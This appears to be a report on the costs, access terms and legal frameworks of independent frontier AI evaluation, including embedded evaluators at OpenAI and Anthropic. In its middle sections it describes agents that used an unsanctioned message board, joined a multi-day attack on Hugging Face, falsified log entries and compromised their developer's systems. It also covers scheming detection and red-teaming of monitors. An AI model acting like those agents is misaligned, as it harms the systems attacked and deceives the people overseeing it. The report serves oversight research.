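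Developers also fear that confidential material will leak. Anthropic says some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to receive only the information they need, and to show beforehand that they can protect it.

Supervision also adds to the cost, because someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and control what information leaves the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that the few employees who know how to do this may have no time to spare.

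The most detailed attempt to sort these risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) matches types of access with types of harm and rates each combination as low, medium or high risk. It rates the risk of theft as medium for sending prompts to a model, because of distillation, and high for reading the model's internals. Being able to change the internals is the most dangerous overall, since an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor.

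They then propose protections for each harm and say who should provide them. The developer would provide the technical protections, including isolated environments from which nobody can export weights, and access that expires automatically. Contracts and most procedures, such as staff screening and security training, would be a joint responsibility. Evaluators would have to pass a security assessment before receiving access. A small evaluator would find that requirement hardest to meet, because security costs are largely fixed.

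Some of these protections would also make the evaluation worse. Hurel and colleagues want to limit the opportunities for attack without limiting the evaluation, but the protections they list include restricted API access, short windows for red-teaming and reviews of suspicious query patterns. Thousands of repeated rollouts, which an evaluator needs for a precise result, might look much like distillation. The developer would have to know the test plan in advance to tell them apart, and an evaluator may not want to reveal it.

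The ratings are based on published research and on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are theoretical. Most of their examples do not involve third-party evaluation. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. That leak is a good reason not to send out copies of the weights, but it is little evidence of the danger of showing log-probabilities to a team that works through the developer's own servers.

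The theft of METR's API key is more relevant because it happened to an evaluator. METR lost credits, but no model was stolen. An automatic expiry date or a spending limit on the key would have reduced the loss without making METR's tests less informative.

Developers can allow much deeper access without letting the weights leave their servers. Tlaie and Farrell call one version "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but considered this unfeasible in 2025. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of hardware that hides the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. An enclave still requires everyone to be online at the same time, and related privacy tools are too slow for very large computations.

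The objection about staff time may be the easiest to answer. Charnock and colleagues recommend one contact person for each evaluation and standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate from scratch each time. Hurel and colleagues similarly argue for shared definitions of access, shared security practices and regular exchange of information about incidents. The objections seem weakest against AL2, where contracts and controlled APIs already address most of the risk. White-box access to a closed model has a shorter track record, and developers have better reason to introduce it slowly.

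### What the law requires

The European Union sets out access terms in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the safety chapter covers developers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of these. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

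Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks, with two exemptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer is exempt if it has already shown the model to be about as safe as a comparable one, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and could not. The second exemption could weaken the rule, because qualified evaluators are scarce. Good evaluators may also decline if a developer offers a week of limited access.

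The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". Its examples of adequate access include activations, gradients and model versions with the fewest safeguards, and it treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum a signatory must provide, but accept that others may read the code differently. On their reading, the one-week access periods evaluators had for the two Claude models in 2025 would usually be too short.

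The terms for testing after release are more concrete. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too. Free access removes the token bill, which can be a university group's largest cash cost, but not the cost of staff or security. Signatories also may not train on evaluators' test runs without permission, which helps private tests stay useful for longer.

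The code also bars developers from delaying publication for more than 30 working days after they learn of the findings, unless the circumstances are exceptional, such as when publication would materially increase the danger. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. Testing for 20 working days and then waiting another 30 to publish takes ten weeks, by which time a newer model may be on sale.

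California requires less. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. As signed, the act does not require developers to use an outside evaluator or to give one any particular access.

### Routes for everyone else

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer and test the public product as paying customers. They can start immediately without approval, but they see the model only after release. Safety filters may hide what it can do, and ordinary rate limits can leave them with too few runs for a reliable result. Developers' terms of use also commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, which red-teaming attempts to do. Researchers who break these terms may lose their accounts partway through a study.

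Credit programmes reduce the cost but don't usually change the type of access. In 2025 OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gave credits to people working on AI safety and alignment. UK AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt on long hacking tasks. At that price, $1,000 buys 100 attempts, which isn't enough to try each of its 71 tasks twice. Established evaluators can receive far more. The free credits stolen from METR, for example, were worth about $600,000.

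Through Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, OpenAI checks the identity of cybersecurity researchers and then lets them use models that refuse fewer requests. Hurel and colleagues note that the program covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help someone studying biological risks.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for researchers who test in good faith, under which developers would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts matters because a suspension costs the company nothing and can end a project overnight. Hurel and colleagues include safe-harbour clauses among their recommended contract terms, but these would protect only researchers who already have a contract.

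The EU code contains a limited safe harbour. Signatories may not take legal or technical action against outside evaluators because of their testing or what they publish. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The protection covers evaluators who receive access under the code, and signatories set the criteria for choosing them. A graduate student who finds a flaw through an ordinary account may not be protected.

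### Models that anyone can download

None of these restrictions applies in the same way to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator can fine-tune such a model, switch off its refusals and examine every activation without the developer's cooperation. The evaluator has no deadline, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy, so another team can repeat the test years later. The evaluator can also keep its questions secret by running the model on its own machines.

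Hardware is then the main cost of running the test. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte. Holding it requires 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and 16 would leave some memory for running it. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Hugging Face's estimate for METR's research tasks, 16 chips cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 for a month of continuous use. An evaluator who needs only the model's answers can pay far less by using a hosted version, as in the $44 run of DeepSeek V4 Flash on EarthVerse.

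Downloading a model doesn't provide everything in AL3, because the developer may keep its training data and internal test results private. Testing also usually starts too late to influence the release, and the developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The gap depends on what the test measures. On the office tasks described earlier, Kimi K3 trailed Claude Opus 5 by much more when every attempt had to succeed than on a single attempt.

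For an evaluator with little money and no connections, complete access to an open model may be worth a delay of several months. The evaluator can show what anyone with enough hardware can now do without safeguards, and can develop methods to use later on closed models. But testing open models cannot show whether a closed model due for release next week has an ability that no open model has reached.

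## Investigations and assessments inside the companies

Even an evaluator who has a model's weights learns little about what earlier versions did during training or whether the company noticed. In 2026, several evaluators investigated these questions inside the companies, where the records and staff are. An evaluator working inside a company may not need to build a new test, but has to spend money on searching enormous logs, learning how the company works, and negotiating what the public may read.

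### Why testing the finished model was not enough

In September 2026, Apollo Research argued for investigating AI risks from inside the companies. Besides the timing problem described earlier, it argued that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. For example, monitoring may not cover every place where the model runs, or staff may respond badly to an alarm. An evaluator cannot learn either by sending prompts to the released model. Models also increasingly recognise tests, and Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that this weakens the evidence from outside testing. Records of a model's real work inside a company should be less affected, because that work was not a test.

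Apollo's best example is an incident in July. OpenAI was running experiments on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them began communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Even an expensive test of the finished product would not have covered that model.

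Outsiders have begun to test such procedures directly. METR's publications include red-teaming exercises on the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents. If such an exercise took two people three weeks, their wages would come to $12,000 to $24,000, based on the $100,000 to $200,000 a year (or $400 to $800 a working day) assumed earlier for skilled technical staff. Whatever its budget, an evaluator also needs the company's permission to do this work.

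Before the incident, METR had tried a version of inside access in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, which assessed the risks from AI agents the companies use internally. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI, as mentioned earlier. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

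Detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, takes skills that building models does not. Apollo Research also argues that an outside group can gather those skills in one place and spread their cost over several developers. It concedes that this works only if such assessments become normal, not if a single cooperative company arranges one. Embedding a team in each company also reduces the saving, because the team has to learn each company's systems from scratch and confidentiality limits what it can take to the next one.

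### Turning access into evidence

In response to the September pledges, Brookings objected that access is not evidence and asked how to make sure the results are useful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

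Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says embedding evaluators in a company "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes building each assessment around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove, as auditors do in other high-stakes industries.

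Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took part in the investigation of the July incident, thinks the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

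Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will examine claims including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that strong tests do not bring any out. One clear counterexample would refute either claim. Supporting them means searching a vast record, finding nothing, and then showing that the search would have found subversion if there were any. The cost therefore depends on the result, as it did for the failed runs in AutoformBench. Finding subversion may be cheap, while ruling it out can use as much computing as anybody will supply.

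Cotra and the companies also disagree about who needs to see the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see confidential material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Apollo argues that a third party can make a claim more credible by examining sensitive material and reporting only its conclusion. This approach is quick and protects trade secrets, but readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards that way. Publishing more evidence would take longer and need more negotiation, but other researchers could check it and learn from it.

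### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July incident is the best-documented example of what work inside a company costs. METR employees Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk spent six days at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. METR took no fee, in line with its standard policy, but accepted free API credits and estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth.

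The original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice after its draft reports pointed out gaps in the data.

| Visit | Purpose | Transcripts available | Token limit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | The investigation as first planned | About 285 | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | Ask how OpenAI had selected the data, run more experiments | About 285 | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | Analyse a much fuller set of data | About 1,300 | 400 million |

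Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. Suppose the average was 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read one transcript and more than 160 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The team instead had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents often managed large trees of other agents and returned a small number of passages for people to inspect.

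In this case the computing was worth far more than the wages, the reverse of the usual relation. At the rates used above, 18 person-days on site would cost between $7,200 and $14,400. Even if all three people had worked full-time for the four weeks between the start of the investigation and publication on 26 August, their wages would have been $24,000 to $48,000. The credits were worth at least eight times as much. Providing them presumably cost OpenAI less than the list price, but a nonprofit without free credits would have had to pay close to $400,000.

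The token limits mattered because each new question can require another pass through the transcripts. On the same assumption about length, one pass through all 1,300 would take nearly three hours at 40 million tokens a minute and about 16 minutes at 400 million. In 20 hours of work on site, the lower limit would allow seven passes and the higher one more than 70. The team also needed OpenAI to switch off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters, which had interfered with the analysis because the transcripts were full of hacking.

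OpenAI also contributed staff time. Nine of its researchers spoke with the team in some depth during a busy period, and others assembled data. Some requests still required too many resources. For example, the transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within its limits on time and computing. The team estimated the times by its own method and checked the estimates against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

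The team also had to check how much data was missing, so it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Because many transcripts had gaps, though, it had only a bit more than 90% of what the agents did there. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsified entries it found were all small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

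The AI analysis was the weakest part of the investigation. The agents that did it wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and left out the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too favorable to that agent. It was also partly investigating itself, since about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

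METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI. A second model from a different developer could have checked the first model's work, but this would have raised the cost and required OpenAI to let another company's system read its confidential transcripts.

### What the agreement left out

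OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated, whether they hid their actions, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, from 26 June to 13 July.

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not cover assessing OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation, or plans to prevent a repeat. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were outside the agreed scope. The team also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

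The answer about the benchmark shows that a narrow inquiry can be useful. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. Having an expert solve each task beforehand is one of the larger costs of building a test, but here it could have helped identify the impossible tasks, and leaving them out might have saved much more.

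METR and Redwood Research secured the right to publish the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. The private version of the report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details about the main model's training. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

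OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Bak-Coleman found the same weakness in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. METR deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, but readers still can't tell how the report would have differed without it.

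### From six days to two months

METR has also published *A proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks*. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Investigations longer than the one in August would be one way to inform the public, and the August figures allow a rough estimate of their cost.

The August investigation used about $67,000 in credits a day, so 60 days at that rate would cost $4 million. But the lower limits on the first two visits probably held spending down. If spending rose in proportion to the limits, the team used about $129,000 a day on the last visit, and 60 days at that rate would cost $7.7 million. A wider search or more experiments on the models would add to either figure.

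OpenAI allowed 400 million tokens a minute on the last visit, which is enough for an evaluator to process 24 billion input tokens an hour. The cost depends almost entirely on which model processes them.

| Input price per million tokens | Cost of one hour at the full limit | Hours that $4 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (Claude Fable 5) | $240,000 | 17 |
| $0.20 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $4,800 | 833 |
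| $0.02 (GPT-5.6 Luna, cached input) | $480 | 8,333 |

At the full limit, $4 million would cover less than a day of continuous reading with a model at Fable 5's price, or about 35 days with Luna. Running Luna continuously for the whole two months (about 1,440 hours) would cost $6.9 million. The high limit is therefore mostly useful for short bursts, when investigators have a new question and want an answer the same day. These sums exclude output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

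A cheaper model would save a great deal of money, but GPT-5.6 Sol made serious mistakes when it analysed long transcripts in the August investigation, and a weaker model would probably make more. An evaluator could use a cheap model to sort the transcripts and pay for a strong one to study those that look suspicious. Like the cheap screens described earlier, this would fail if the first model missed the transcripts that mattered.

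Wages would remain a small part of the total. Six people working for two months amount to one person-year, which costs $100,000 to $200,000, or at most 5% of $4 million. Unless a funder pays for the computing, an investigation of this size depends on the company under investigation to donate it.

### The arrangements now running

Four assessors signed agreements with OpenAI in November: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Anthropic had given METR internal access a month earlier. It is also working with SecureBio and, under a separate investment agreement, with the consultancy Accenture.

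| Evaluator and company | People | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (July–August 2026) | 3 | 6 days | Data that OpenAI supplied, conversations with nine researchers | Own conclusions, OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic (from October 2026) | 6 | Ongoing | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace | Own conclusions, Anthropic can redact non-public information |
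| Apollo Research at OpenAI (announced November 2026) | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI (first phase) | – | – | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from one large training run | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | The models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

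At the same wage rates, METR's six people at Anthropic would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million a year, and Apollo's six at OpenAI would cost $200,000 to $400,000 for the four months. Neither range includes managers, lawyers or computing. Keeping a team of six all year at each of the four companies in METR's spring pilot would take 24 people and cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million. Recruiting 24 such people may be harder than raising the money, because the companies want to hire them too.

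Evaluators who work on the company's premises and equipment probably avoid some of the security costs described earlier, since the most sensitive material can stay on the company's machines. The company then also controls the evaluators' tools, data and access to the premises.

#### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's first two reports on its work inside Anthropic, both released on 5 November, provide the clearest evidence on publication. The French technology site Clubic had announced the arrangement under a headline saying that Anthropic would not be able to silence the evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. That appears to be true, but the claim covers only the conclusions, not the rest of a report.

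METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's assessment of the danger that AI could take over much of AI development. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's report and a large amount of other confidential data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator under Anthropic's complete control could hardly have published that disagreement.

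The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It shows the limits of the arrangement, because METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

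METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers have the most to gain from seeing evidence when it is this ambiguous, but here they have to rely on METR's interpretation. METR's earlier reports on the spring pilot and the July incident said that companies had redacted nothing important, apart from the exceptions they noted. Three reports are too few to establish a pattern, and the speed of a company's research is an unusually sensitive subject. Even so, deeper access may produce findings that are better supported but harder for others to check.

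#### OpenAI's narrower terms

Apollo Research's team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's control, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the access as "scoped", so it is narrower than an employee's. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

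Under another of those terms, Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which could add a lot of work. For instance, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo must get OpenAI's confirmation or find proof in the logs before publishing this. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

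EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo saying that OpenAI narrowed the pilot's work, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale also told the outlet's readers that the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Six people's wages for four months must be paid even if the access is too limited to produce an answer.

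METR's first assessment under the November agreements has a narrower subject but may go deeper. It covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access and resources. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

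Goodfire's researchers will study the inner workings of models in training, chiefly to help OpenAI's staff monitor and correct them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent judgement than METR's or Apollo's assessments should.

#### Measured against the Evaluator Forum's conditions

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The AI Evaluator Forum tries to set some in its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The conditions, described earlier, cover ownership, payment, conflicts of interest and editorial control.

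The conditions on ownership and payment are fairly easy to check. METR took no fee for its August investigation, so its payment could not depend on its findings, though the free credits were still a benefit from the company under investigation. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. If the purchase had gone ahead, Goodfire could not have met the forum's condition on ownership.

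Editorial control is harder to judge because METR chose its own conclusions in every report described here, but OpenAI and Anthropic could remove the evidence for them. Some redaction is reasonable, since a published training method could help a rival or an attacker. The evaluator's right to say what kind of evidence is missing, and how much it mattered, is therefore very useful to readers. It would be more useful if someone independent of both sides could review disputed redactions, although that person would need the same clearance, time and technical knowledge as the evaluator.

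None of the forum's conditions gives an evaluator power over a company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold. That report counts against the broadest version of the criticism, but not against the point about withdrawal. Until a law or a binding contract guarantees access, an evaluator could hire and train six people for this work and then be refused access.

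## What governments can afford

Unlike private evaluators, governments can pay for tests out of taxes and pass laws that oblige developers to cooperate. The UK, the EU and the US have each made good use of only part of this advantage. The UK has a large testing institute with no legal right to see a model. The EU can demand access but has fewer specialists to use it. The US is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent company, but gives its testing centre a fraction of the UK institute's budget.

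| Public evaluator | Latest budget | Staff | Computing | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion | None, relies on voluntary agreements |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10–11 million in fiscal year 2026, $28 million requested for 2027 | – | – | None of its own, early access is voluntary |
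| EU AI Office | €9.08 million for outside technical work, total – | Over 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit | – | Can evaluate models, demand information and apply sanctions |

A dash marks a missing figure. The table also leaves out the institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, India and China, so it isn't a world ranking.

### Where the UK institute's money goes

UK AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year but does not break this down into wages, computing, grants and contracts. As a rough estimate, if 100 technical employees each cost £120,000 to £200,000 a year, including pension, taxes and office space, they account for £12 million to £20 million. The institute also says it can award more than £15 million in grants. Even if it paid out £15 million in a single year, £31 million to £39 million would remain for policy and operations staff, contractors,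 tokens, machines and security.

The grants mostly pay for research into making AI safer, and only indirectly for tests. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes one £5 million programme that can fund at least 25 projects at up to £200,000 each. A full grant would cover one or two skilled researchers for a year.

The £1.5 billion of computing is the value of national supercomputers that the institute shares with other researchers but has priority in using. It is separate from the institute's budget. These machines are useful for studying open-weight models, training models to bring out hidden abilities, and developing new methods. They can't run a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights, so the institute still depends on the developer's servers for most frontier models.

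DSIT (2026), the government department then responsible for the institute, reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, about one a month since its launch in November 2023. Dividing £66 million by 12 models, a year's worth at that rate, gives £5.5 million per model, but this overstates the cost of testing because much of the money goes on research.

The number of models also doesn't show how deeply UK AISI tested each one. Under the tiers it described in 2024, a model that raised no concern in automated tests needed no further testing. At the time, the institute focused on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, models acting on their own, and the strength of safeguards. It said the science was too new for a test to certify a model as safe.

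### The price of a thorough year

The prices in earlier sections are enough to estimate what a government would pay to test ten models a year thoroughly, excluding the wages of its permanent staff.

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hacking tests on ten models, 71 tasks five times each | $35,500 |
| About 3,000 realistic alignment audits on each of ten models | $580,000 |
| Two laboratory uplift trials | $3.8 million |
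| Timing people on 30 month-long tasks | $0.5–2.5 million |
| Ten unpublished software flaws for a hard hacking test | $0.5–1 million |
| A new set of biology questions, at the price of LAB-Bench | $2.9 million |
| Total | $8.3–10.8 million |

The total is rough because the audit costs are calculated for models priced like Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the figure for each large item comes from a single project or one executive's estimate. It also leaves out the cost of security, white-box research and investigations inside companies.

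At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, this programme would take 10% to 13% of the UK institute's annual budget. CAISI would have to spend between four-fifths and all of a $10 million budget on it, leaving little or nothing to pay the people who run the tests. The programme would take 30% to 39% of a $28 million budget. Of the three budgets, only the UK institute's is clearly large enough for both thorough testing and a large research staff.

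The UK's budget is also growing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards, but gives no period for the funding. The money would raise annual funding by 45% if spread over four years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

The same package includes a new laboratory for detecting biological threats with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in model credits, three times the testing institute's annual budget. The UK government will be accepting a large gift from two developers whose models it also tests, although the laboratory is not meant to evaluate models and the credits presumably cost the companies less than their list price.

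### The EU buys in expertise and can insist on access

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, has more than 140 staff. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The rest of the office has other duties, including supporting AI research and industry. The UK's 100 technical staff are therefore best compared with the safety unit, though other units may also employ some technologists.

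The office makes up part of the difference with contractors. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots. Five lots each cover one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society

Contractors run workshops that map how harm could occur, then develop evaluations. The average lot is worth about €1.5 million, roughly the cost of one laboratory uplift trial. That is enough to adapt existing tests and write new ones in each area, but not to run large experiments on people.

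Europe can also draw on the expertise of a scientific panel, to which it appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Under the AI Act, the panel can advise on evaluation methods and alert the AI Office when its members suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. Members must be independent of AI developers, which rules out many people with recent experience building frontier models. Because they are outside advisers, they don't add the capacity of 60 full-time testers.

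The EU's main advantage is legal. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself, require information and corrective measures from developers, and apply sanctions. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can start an evaluation to judge compliance when a developer's information is not enough, or to investigate a serious risk, especially after an alert from the panel. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through the API or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

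These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, and they suit investigations better than routine testing before every release. The Commission has to decide that it needs an evaluation, request access and be ready to defend its decision in court, but a new model may be replaced within months. The Code of Practice covers routine tests by requiring developers to arrange and accept outside evaluation. The Commission's own power then serves mainly as a threat, which is credible only if the AI Office has staff who can carry out an evaluation.

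### The US has the models but little testing money

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

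Thirty days of access would be generous by recent standards, since outside evaluators had about a week with two Claude models in 2025. It is also slightly longer than the 20 working days in the EU code. But the framework sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the natural body to do the testing. NIST says in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) that it would pay for CAISI to lead US testing of commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. CAISI would also analyse leading Chinese models and assess the state of AI progress. Other agencies seem to take part in reviews of new models, but how they divide the work is unclear. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing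 Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was withholding information about the framework.

CAISI's funding is easier to trace, although the sources differ slightly. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for full funding of NIST's AI work, reports that the last appropriation included $55 million for AI at NIST, of which $10 million was for CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the congressional statement, which allows "up to" $10 million, so that figure is a maximum. NIST's own figure for CAISI is $11.0 million.

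If CAISI spent $10 million evenly over the year, it would have about $820,000 for each 30-day window, including wages. If it had to test three models in the same window, it would have about $270,000 for each. METR's investigation at OpenAI used more than $270,000 in credits alone. The $28 million request would raise the figure to about $770,000 per model. CAISI may also get free model access and help from other agencies, which would lower its costs.

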